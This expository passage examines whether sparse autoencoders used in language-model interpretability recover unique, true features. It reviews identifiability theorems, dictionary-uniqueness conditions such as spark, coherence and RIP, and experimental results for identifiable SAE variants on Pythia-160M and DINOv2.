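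Nelson and colleagues tested two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M. They aligned the vectors from the penultimate layer (the input to the last linear layer) and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors. The best reordering of coordinates left an error of 0.219, the best rigid map 0.150, and the best linear map 0.131. They describe the linear alignment as excellent, but the largest distance can be much greater than a typical one, so an error of 13% may not be small. It is also several times larger than the 0.036 and 0.048 they found for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images.

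They also tried to fix the axes by running ICA on each model separately. This lowered the error to 0.202, achieving only 25% of the improvement from the best rigid map, which was computed using both models. They prove that ICA can resolve the remaining linear ambiguity, but only if the algorithm converges to a clear solution in both models. The Pythia result suggests that this condition is at best partly met in the final layer.

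Agreement is imperfect partly because real models' predictions are similar rather than identical. Nielsen and colleagues (2025), cited by Nelson and colleagues, showed that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of difference between predictions, can fail to reflect differences between penultimate layers. This may happen because we obtain $f(x)$ by solving equations in the log ratios of token probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence but changes the log ratio with a common token by about 6.9. Errors that hardly affect the training loss can therefore have a large effect on the solution.

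### From agreement to the true variables

For SAEs, we'd like a theorem that relates the representation to the variables that generated the text. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove one for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use. They assume that the true variables form a vector $u$ of length 1, so that $u$ lies on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each class $c$ has a central direction $v_c$ on the sphere, and its examples cluster around that direction with density

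$$p(u \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa\, v_c^\top u}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how tight the clusters are. An injective function $G$ turns $u$ into the observed input, $x = G(u)$. There must be enough classes, and their directions must be sufficiently spread out. If a continuous encoder $f$ and a linear classifier together minimise the loss, the theorem says that $f(G(u))$ is a linear function of $u$.

We can see why by using the previous derivation with the true process in place of the second model. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true probability of class $c$ proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, v_c^\top u)$. A perfectly trained classifier has to match these probabilities. Writing $w_c$ for its output vectors and absorbing any scaling constant into them, we get

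$$(w_c - w_{c'})^\top f(G(u)) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'})^\top u$$

for every pair of classes. With enough pairs, we can solve for $f(G(u))$ as a linear function of $u$. So the representation is linear because the assumptions make the log probability ratios linear in the true variables. If those ratios depended on $u$ in some other way, a perfect classifier would have to learn that other dependence.

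Even when the data satisfied the assumptions, recovery got worse as the number of variables grew. In simulations with 100 classes, predicting the true variables from the representation gave an $R^2$ of 99.8% with five dimensions, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with 20. With five dimensions but much tighter clusters, the $R^2$ was 65.5%. These failures must come from limited data or imperfect training. Language models have far more dimensions but also far more data, so we can't infer from the simulations how well recovery would work for them.

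The tests on images are encouraging but limited. On photographs of a robot arm, a linear readout from a trained network correlated with the arm's horizontal position at 0.83, compared with 0.14 for a readout from the pixels. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linear classifiers detected most of the annotated properties significantly better than chance. But classifiers could also detect some properties, such as brightness, from untrained networks or from the raw images. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated properties probably aren't the true variables.

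Next-token prediction is a form of classification, with tokens as the classes, but the theorem's assumptions fit text badly. All the contexts that precede "the" would have to form a single cluster, as would those that precede "is", and every cluster would have to be equally tight. A more basic problem is that the theorem as stated requires an injective function that turns each point on a sphere into a different text. No such function exists, because a sphere contains uncountably many points and there are only countably many finite texts, so the theorem can't apply. Khemakhem and colleagues had to withdraw their own claim about discrete observations, so this problem may not be easy to solve.

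### The layers that SAEs read

A theorem about the final layer, however strong, would not apply to most SAEs, because they take their input from inner layers. Roeder and colleagues' algebra doesn't work for inner layers because the layers between an inner activation and the prediction are nonlinear.

Nelson and colleagues prove a result for inner layers by limiting how much the later layers distort distances. Write $e(x)$ for the inner representation and $q$ for the later layers, so that the output is $q(e(x))$. They assume that $q$ is smooth and injective, and that the inner representations fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. They also assume that $q$ is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant $1+L$. This means that for any two nearby points $a$ and $b$,

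$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|a-b\| \le \|q(a)-q(b)\| \le (1+L)\,\|a-b\|$$

Suppose two trainings produce exactly the same outputs, so that $q(e(x)) = q'(e'(x))$. The function $T = q'^{-1} \circ q$ then turns the first model's inner representations into the second's. Each half of $T$ changes distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so $T$ changes them by at most $(1+L)^2$. An older theorem in geometry states that a map that nearly preserves distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly. The inner representations therefore agree up to a rigid map (a combination of rotation, reflection and translation), with an error of at most

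$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two inner representations and $c_D$ depends only on the number of dimensions $D$.

This is stronger than agreement up to a general linear map, because it preserves angles and lengths. But the bound is informative only for tiny distortions. Nelson and colleagues give $c_3 \approx 18.8$, so in three dimensions the permitted error exceeds the diameter of the whole representation once $L$ passes about 0.0014. The constant grows quickly with dimension, as the formula for $c_D$ gives only about 2.5 in one dimension. SAEs are applied to activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Actual agreement could be much better than the bound guarantees. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, Nelson and colleagues found that two runs agreed more closely when their decoders distorted distances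 less. They argue that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but say that the condition is difficult to test.

The proof requires the two models' outputs to be exactly equal, but Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to language models by taking the penultimate layer as the output, and Roeder and colleagues' result fixes this layer only up to a linear map. Suppose the later layers change nothing, so that $L = 0$ and the bound on the error is zero. Two models could still have inner representations that differ by a tenfold stretch along one axis, with output vectors that compensate for it. Their predictions would be identical, but no rigid map would align their inner representations. Treating the log probabilities as the output could repair the argument, since these are exactly equal, but then the whole path from the inner layer to the log probabilities would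 have to nearly preserve distances.

The theorem is also harder to apply to a transformer's inner activations because later attention blocks read the activations of earlier tokens, so one token's inner activation doesn't determine its final vector. The theorem would have to treat the activations of all the tokens in a context as one long vector, and the rigid map could then mix numbers from different tokens. Injectivity is also doubtful, because GPT-2 and Pythia subtract the mean of a vector's entries just before the output matrix. Two vectors that differ only in this mean after the last block therefore lead to the same prediction.

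In language models, Nelson and colleagues tested only the penultimate layer. For inner layers, the evidence for linear agreement between models still comes more from experiments than from proof.

### From linear recovery to sparse coding

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use Reizinger and colleagues' theorem as the first step of an argument for methods like SAEs. The argument runs as follows:

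1. Training makes the network's representation a linear function of the true variables.
2. Those variables are sparse, so sparse coding can recover them from the representation, up to order and scale.
3. Nobody can observe the true variables, so researchers check the result by measuring how interpretable the recovered features are.

They illustrate the linearity with pictures. An image network's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for an elephant alone and a pink ball alone. Across ten such examples, the sum resembled the vector for the combined picture significantly more than a baseline did. The same wasn't true of the raw pixels.

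The first two steps make incompatible assumptions, as Klindt and colleagues partly acknowledge. The first step uses a theorem that assumes as many true variables as dimensions. Those variables are dense, because a random point on the sphere has hardly any zero entries. Under superposition, there are more variables than dimensions, and the variables are sparse. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the linear relation in the case where an SAE would need it.

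Predictions alone also cannot determine how strongly each feature is active, even when they determine the representation vector up to a linear map. For example, if three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and all three features are equally strong, their contributions cancel out. A model whose predictions depend only on the resulting vector then makes the same predictions as if no feature were active. Recovering the strengths requires sparsity, under conditions studied in the theory of sparse dictionaries.

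The third step depends on the assumption that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. This is plausible for a latent that responds to both elephants and balls, but less so for the mixture of "animal" and "plural" that could pass the word-intrusion test. Klindt and colleagues also point out that human judgements of similarity depend on context. Given "apple", "orange" and "android", a person thinking of fruit would pick "android" as the intruder, but one thinking of operating systems would pick "orange". An interpretability score can therefore help compare methods, but a high score doesn't show that the first two steps succeeded.

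### Features that don't fit a single direction

Some information can't be represented as a sum of independent concepts. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "a blue triangle and a red square". Adding vectors for blue, triangle, red and square gives the same representation as it would for "a red triangle and a blue square". A model that distinguishes the two must represent something more, such as a separate direction for "blue triangle" or a link between colour and position. An SAE could learn latents for such combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and each would then look like a basic feature.

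Other features may need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. We can picture this by placing day $k$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

An invertible linear map can turn the circle of seven days into an ellipse, but it can't put the days in order along a line. Neither of the circle's two coordinates has a natural meaning, and rotated axes would describe the circle just as well. Reizinger and colleagues left periodic variables such as orientation out of their tests on standard image data sets because networks may represent them on curved surfaces.

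An SAE could still reconstruct the days perfectly by learning seven atoms, one for each day, and activating a single latent at a time. The labels "Monday" to "Sunday" would fit the latents exactly, and no description could use fewer active latents. But the order of the week would appear only in the angles between atoms, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. If the language model computes "two days after Monday" by rotating around the circle, a researcher who read the latents one at a time would see Monday switch off and Wednesday switch on, but not the rotation that connects them.

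## When a sparse dictionary and its codes are unique

Sparsity can pick out the true features only if no other description of the activation uses as few features. Researchers in signal processing worked out conditions under which the sparsest description is unique, first for a known dictionary and then for one learned from the data.

Let $x$ again be an activation with $d$ entries. Let $D$ be a dictionary of $m$ unit-length atoms $w_1, \dots, w_m$, and let $z$ be a code with at most $k$ non-zero latents.

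### Spark and coherence

Take the activation $x = (3, 1)$ and four atoms in the plane, two along the axes and two along the diagonals:

$$w_1 = (1,0), \quad w_2 = (0,1), \quad w_3 = \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}, \quad w_4 = \frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2}$$

Any two of these atoms span the plane, so each of the six pairs gives an exact code. Four of the codes have no negative entries, so an ordinary SAE could produce them:

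| Atoms | Latent values | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ (axes) | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| $w_3$ and $w_4$ (diagonals) | 2.83 and 1.41 | 4.24 |
| $w_1$ and $w_3$ | 2 and 1.41 | 3.41 |
| $w_2$ and $w_4$ | 4 and 4.24 | 8.24 |

If the model built $x$ from two features along the diagonals, we couldn't tell by counting active latents. The L1 penalty would again favour a wrong code, the third one.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. It is 3 in this example, because any three vectors in a plane are dependent and no two of these atoms are parallel. Suppose two different codes give the same activation, so that $D(z - z') = 0$. The atoms on which the codes differ are then linearly dependent, so the codes differ on at least $\text{spark}(D)$ atoms. A code with fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ active latents is therefore sparser than every other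 code for the same activation. With a spark of 3, this result covers only codes with one active latent.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that atoms with random Gaussian entries have the highest possible spark, $d+1$, with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, any code with up to 384 active latents would then be the unique sparsest code for its $x$. But finding the spark of a given dictionary requires searching through subsets of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. The spark also does not account for noise. Two atoms whose directions differ by a thousandth of a degree count as independent, although a tiny error in $x$ would make them indistinguishable.

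The coherence $\mu$, which depends only on pairs of atoms, is much easier to compute. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used it to bound the number of active latents. If an activation has an exact code with

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active latents, that code is the sparsest one, and no other code is equally sparse. To see why, take any $p$ atoms and write down their Gram matrix, the table of their inner products. It has ones on the diagonal and entries of at most $\mu$ in size elsewhere. If $(p-1)\mu < 1$, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, which makes the matrix invertible and the atoms independent. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and the spark argument does the rest. The four atoms in the plane have a coherence of 0.71, which gives a bound of 1.21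 and again covers only one active latent.

Under the same condition, two practical algorithms are guaranteed to find the code. One picks the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. The other, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), builds the code one atom at a time. At each step it picks the atom that best matches what remains of the activation, uses least squares to refit the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, and subtracts the resulting fit from the activation.

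OMP's guarantee doesn't depend on how strong the active latents are, unlike Makhzani and Frey's condition for a one-step encoder. If the strongest active latent has value $z_1$, its atom's projection is at least $z_1(1 - \mu(k-1))$, while an inactive atom's projection is at most $z_1\mu k$. The coherence bound ensures that the strongest latent's projection is larger. OMP only needs an active atom to have the largest projection in each round, whereas a one-step encoder needs even the weakest active latent's projection to be larger than every inactive one's.

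### The bound at the size of an SAE

Superposition puts a floor under the coherence. For $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, the Welch bound is

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.0325, so the uniqueness bound is at most 15.9. The bound therefore guarantees unique codes only up to $k = 15$, even for a dictionary that reaches this minimum $\mu$. Nelson and colleagues use $k = 40$ for SAEs of this size.

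The limit is much lower for an ordinary dictionary than for the perfect one. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to about three active latents. A single pair of nearly opposite atoms, which SAE dictionaries often contain, pushes the coherence close to 1 and removes the guarantee. The bound is crude here, because an SAE with non-negative latents can easily tell two opposite atoms apart.

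Knowing the dictionary's structure can extend the uniqueness guarantee to codes with more active latents. Suppose the dictionary consists of two sets of 768 atoms, with the atoms perpendicular within each set and a coherence of 0.036 between the sets. The general bound guarantees uniqueness for up to 14 active latents, while a bound for this structure, $k < 1/\mu$, guarantees it for up to 27.

Like Makhzani and Frey's condition, the coherence bound is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to cover the most confusing choice of atoms and strengths, which may never occur. Bruckstein and colleagues tested a dictionary of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the theorem covered only codes with one active latent. But when they generated activations from randomly chosen atoms, with 100 repetitions at each level of sparsity, both OMP and L1 minimisation recovered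 codes with up to 26 active latents. This is encouraging for SAEs, but features in text don't occur together at random. If similar features also tend to be active together, the confusing cases will be much more common than in the simulation.

### Noise and groups of atoms

SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so uniqueness has to survive some error. Suppose a code $z_0$ satisfies the coherence bound and reconstructs $x$ to within a distance $\epsilon$. Bruckstein and colleagues report that the sparsest code $z$ within the same tolerance must then satisfy

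$$\|z - z_0\|_2^2 \le \frac{4\epsilon^2}{1 - \mu(2k-1)}$$

In the best possible dictionary of 4,096 atoms, the error in the code is at most $3.2\epsilon$ when $k = 10$ and $8.4\epsilon$ when $k = 15$. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so a typical reconstruction error was about 0.4 times as long as the activation. If $\epsilon$ is that large, the bound for $k = 10$ allows the two codes to differ by more than the activation's length.

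The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$. The difference between two codes with $k$ active latents has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If the property holds for all such differences with $\delta < 1$, different codes always give different activations. Codes whose reconstructions lie within $\epsilon$ of each other then differ by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$.

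For one group of atoms, $\delta$ is the largest distance between 1 and any eigenvalue of the group's Gram matrix. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie roughly between 0.46 and 1.75, so $\delta$ is about 0.75. Two typical supports of 40 latents are therefore distinguishable in a random dictionary, even though its coherence guarantee only covers supports of up to about three latents. But RIP must hold for every group of 80 atoms, and there are about $10^{170}$ such groups in a dictionary of 4,096, too many to check.

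### Learning the dictionary as well

All these results assume that $D$ is known. When we have to learn it, other dictionaries might fit the data equally well. *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) addressed this with geometric conditions on the codes.

The geometry is easiest to picture with three atoms along the axes of three-dimensional space and two of them active in every sample. Each sample then lies on one of three planes. If we can find the planes, we can find the atoms without knowing their strengths, because any two of the planes cross in a line along the atom they share.

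This works only if we can identify the planes from the data. Any two samples lie on some plane through the origin, so we need a third on the same plane to show that the plane is real. In general, a support with $k$ latents needs at least $k+1$ samples, with strengths that vary enough for the samples to span the same subspace as its atoms. A simple way to guarantee uniqueness is to require that many samples from every possible support. For $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ supports, so we would need about $10^{98}$ samples, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million.

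Far fewer supports can be enough, because two supports that share exactly one atom determine that atom's direction. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) showed that with random codes, the number of samples needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of atoms. But their result is for a square dictionary, which has as many atoms as dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition.

If the codes are diverse enough and the true dictionary gives different activations for different $k$-sparse codes, then any dictionary with $m$ atoms that reconstructs the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes must match the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms. This holds however the dictionary was found, so the theorem would cover an SAE as well as a classical algorithm if it reached zero error with the right number of atoms. In practice SAEs don't reach zero error, and nobody knows the right number.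 An SAE with spare atoms could use one for the sum of two features that often occur together, which would make the code sparser without corresponding to a feature.

### A dictionary that leaves its codes open

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues adapt this theory to SAEs. Their first theorem shows that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes ambiguous, using a construction much like the four atoms in the plane. For $k = 2$, the dictionary contains the two axes and the directions $(1, \kappa)$ and $(\kappa, 1)$, scaled to unit length, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the activation $(3, 3)$ is the sum of the two axis atoms, each multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the other two atoms, each multiplied by about 2.24.

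Every activation in the plane has a code on either pair. Given any encoder, we can replace its codes with codes on the axes or codes on the other pair without changing any reconstruction. At least one of these replacements has a different support from the original. Both vary continuously with the activation, so requiring a continuous encoder wouldn't exclude them.

For larger $k$, the construction adds $k-2$ more axes and places all the remaining atoms in the same $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 40$, the dictionary could reconstruct only 40 of an activation's 768 dimensions, so no SAE with a reasonable reconstruction error has this structure. Any ambiguity in a trained SAE would have to come from smaller groups of atoms that nearly share a subspace.

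### Conditions on the supports that occur

RIP is impossible to check because it covers every possible support. Nelson and colleagues weaken it to cover only the supports that the SAE uses. Draw two codes at random from the SAE's output on real data, and let $S$ be the set of latents that are active in either one. The dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) at level $\delta$ if the RIP inequality holds for every vector supported on $S$, for almost every such draw. Two nearly identical atoms then cause a problem only if some observed $S$ contains both, but the guarantee applies only to the distribution of activations on which we measured aRIP.

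Their uniqueness theorem also needs assumptions about the codes:

- *Sufficient richness.* For every latent $i$, two observed supports have only $i$ in common. For every pair $i$ and $j$, there are also two disjoint observed supports, one containing $i$ and the other $j$.
- *Sufficient diversity.* For every observed support, the strengths of its $k$ latents vary freely enough to have positive density throughout some region of $k$-dimensional space.

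Richness plays the same role as the crossing planes. It is a strong condition, because it fails whenever one latent is never active without another. For example, if a latent for "plaintiff" is always active with one for legal writing, any two supports that share the first also share the second. Diversity fails if a support represents fewer than $k$ degrees of freedom. Nelson and colleagues regard that as pathological, but a TopK SAE has to use the same $k$ for every token, including tokens that might have much less to represent.

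Under these assumptions, take two SAEs that both satisfy aRIP at a level $\delta < 1$ and whose reconstruction errors never exceed $\epsilon$ in length. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, some reordering $\pi$ and some signs $s_i$ match every atom $w_i$ of the first SAE with an atom $w'_{\pi(i)}$ of the second so that

$$\|w_i - s_i w'_{\pi(i)}\| \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

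Here $\zeta$ measures how diverse the codes are. The same matching also aligns the codes. With everything else fixed, the differences between matched atoms and between aligned codes shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$.

In the proof, the atoms of each support span a subspace of activation space. Because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations well, each subspace of the first must lie close to some subspace of the second. aRIP keeps different subspaces apart, so the match is clear. If two subspaces of the first SAE share only the atom $w_i$, their matches in the second also share exactly one atom, which is the match for $w_i$. Once the atoms agree, aRIP forces the codes to agree too.

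Nelson and colleagues had to repair this proof after their paper was accepted. While checking it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. The argument needs $k$ varied samples that share a support in both SAEs, but the assumption guaranteed this for only one. The new assumption works because the second SAE has finitely many supports, so at least one of them must cover a substantial part of any region. The check also showed that the proof doesn't need the supports to be disjoint. The step from the probability assumption to the varied samples still has only an ordinary written proof, not one checked in Lean.

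The theorem guarantees only statistical identifiability, and it requires a very small error. The formal version needs

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha + 2)}$$

For activations of length 1 and $k = 40$, this limit is below 0.007 even if the atoms in every observed union are perpendicular, because $\zeta$ can't exceed the length of a code. The typical error on Pythia was about 60 times larger. The theorem can help identify what might make SAEs unstable, but it doesn't guarantee that any SAE Nelson and colleagues trained on a real model is stable.

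### Three changes to the SAE

The theory suggested changes to the activation function, the loss and the encoder. TopK allows only positive latents, so a feature that can take either sign needs two opposite atoms. AbsTopK, which Nelson and colleagues take from earlier work, keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so one atom can represent both directions.

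The second change adds a penalty for atoms that are hard to tell apart. For a set $S$ of latents whose Gram matrix $G_S$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{\text{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1$$

This equals the sum of squared cosine similarities between each atom and the others in $S$, averaged over the atoms. Checking all pairs of inputs would take too long, so training uses the $2k$ latents with the largest values before sparsification. These include the active latents and the ones that came closest to replacing them, which are likely to be the most easily confused with them. Estimating the penalty with random vectors makes it fast to compute.

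A low penalty doesn't ensure a low $\delta$, because the penalty averages over eigenvalues while $\delta$ depends on the worst one. Suppose 80 atoms are perpendicular except for one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The penalty is only 0.02, but $\delta$ is 0.9. For comparison, 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions have a penalty of about 0.10.

An SAE with AbsTopK and this penalty is an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-step encoder with a multistep encoder that corrects its code repeatedly:

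$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(A z^{(t-1)} + W(x-b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

The learned matrix $A$ lets latents that are already active change the scores of the others, which a one-step encoder can't do. Nelson and colleagues used five steps.

### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data

The synthetic tests used noiseless 768-dimensional activations generated from 4,096 true atoms. In one version the atoms were independent random directions, and in the other they came from a mixture of clusters, so some were similar. The strengths were Gaussian, and only the 40 largest in absolute value remained active. Each score compares SAEs trained with different seeds. After the atoms are matched, the overlap of two supports is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The OMP column gives the overlap when OMP, instead of the SAEs' own encoders, computes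 the codes from the learned dictionaries.

| True atoms | SAE | Mean squared error | Penalty $\mathcal{R}$ | DCS | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Independent | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Independent | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Independent | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
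| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

With independent atoms, the AbsTopK dictionaries agreed closely, but their encoders selected quite different supports. Using OMP with the same dictionaries raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the one-step encoder caused most of the disagreement. With the multistep encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly, even with 40 active latents, far more than the coherence guarantee covers, and an error of about 0.03, well above what the new theorem allows. The conditions in both theorems are therefore much stricter than necessary for this kind of data.

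The comparison with TopK is less informative because the TopK SAE couldn't have learned the true dictionary. The synthetic strengths can be negative, so it would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 features with either sign, and it had only 4,096.

The penalty made no difference with independent atoms, which were already about as well separated as random directions. With clustered atoms, it more than halved $\mathcal{R}$ and somewhat improved agreement between runs. But iSAE-ME runs agreed far more closely, even though $\mathcal{R}$ returned to 0.230. The true atoms in this test are similar to each other, so an SAE that learned them correctly would have a high penalty. Pushing atoms apart can therefore make training more consistent while moving the dictionary away from the true one. Nelson and colleagues knew the true atoms but reported only agreement between runs, so their scores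 don't show whether this happened.

### Weaker agreement on real activations

They then trained the same four designs on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. The SAEs again had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active.

| Model | SAE | Mean squared error | Penalty $\mathcal{R}$ | DCS | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
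| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

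AbsTopK helped most on Pythia. Its overlap of 0.631 means that two runs share about 31 of their 40 active latents on a typical token, compared with about 23 for TopK. Adding the penalty brought $\mathcal{R}$ close to the value for random atoms and improved agreement between the OMP codes, as the theory suggests. But it reduced agreement between the SAEs' own codes from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, the penalty improved both kinds of agreement.

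The multistep encoder had the opposite effect from the one it had on synthetic data. On both models, it gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement about what the activations contain, with the lowest DCS and overlap (slightly below TopK on Pythia).

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main cause is optimisation, in that a good solution exists but training doesn't reliably reach it. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small. A third explanation fits the results equally well. Real activations may have many sparse descriptions of about the same quality, and a more flexible encoder may be able to reach more of them. Longer training would support the first explanation if it brought the runs together, but the third would look more likely if the runs still disagreed at the same low error.

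On real activations, OMP's codes agreed less than the SAEs' own codes for every SAE design, although OMP had done at least as well on synthetic data. Part of the agreement between SAEs may therefore come from their encoders making similar choices among several codes that the dictionary allows. OMP is greedy and can miss the best code, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

More stable SAEs weren't clearly more useful. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for language-model SAEs, the four Pythia designs all scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at detecting known concepts. TopK did best at removing spurious correlations from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.348 for iSAE and 0.293 for iSAE-ME. Nelson and colleagues note that this test sets latents to zero, which may favour TopK because zero clearly means "absent" when latents can't be negative. iSAE-ME did best at preserving the language model's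 own predictions, which fits its lower reconstruction error.

### Changing the language model instead

All three changes leave the language model as it is. One could instead train the model so that its features are easier to recover. Barez and colleagues include training for sparse features among the methods that build interpretability into a model from the start. One could also add a penalty that keeps feature directions close to perpendicular.

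At least in the final layer, there is some room to lower the coherence, because an invertible linear map can change the angles between feature directions without changing the model's predictions. But the Welch bound limits how low the coherence can go, however the model is trained. The coherence guarantee extends to 40 active latents only if the coherence is below 1/79, which 4,096 directions can't achieve in fewer than 2,474 dimensions. A model with 768 dimensions would need fewer features, fewer of them active at once, or some combinations that never occur.

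A penalty must also be applied to specific directions, and nobody knows the model's true feature directions. Penalizing an SAE's atoms can push them apart without changing the model's features. If the penalty changes the features themselves, the resulting dictionary describes the retrained model. To explain the original model with it, a researcher would have to show that both models compute their answers in the same way.

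## How much a one-step encoder can recover

The uniqueness theorems concern the best code for each activation, but an SAE's encoder computes its code with one linear map and a threshold. Researchers call the difference between the two codes the amortisation gap. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to return an optimal code for every activation and training makes it do so.

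Even an optimal code isn't always the true one. On synthetic data, researchers can compare an encoder's codes directly with the true strengths, as they do in most of the experiments below.

### Soft thresholding on two atoms

Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) is a standard way to search for a sparse code. It starts from $z = 0$ and repeats

$$z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ z + \eta D^\top(x - Dz) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

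where $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ the weight of the L1 penalty. Each step compares every atom with the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained, adjusts the latents accordingly, and then lowers them all by $\eta\lambda$.

Take the atoms $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the activation be $w_1$ itself, so that the true code is $(1, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the code develops as follows:

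| Step | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0 |

The first step activates both latents because the activation resembles both atoms. Later steps lower $z_2$ because $z_1$ already accounts for what the two atoms share. Shrinkage makes the limit 0.9 instead of 1.

Starting from zero, the first step of ISTA is $\max(0, \eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which has the same form as a ReLU encoder. An SAE therefore stops after the equivalent of one ISTA step, before any latent can respond to the others.

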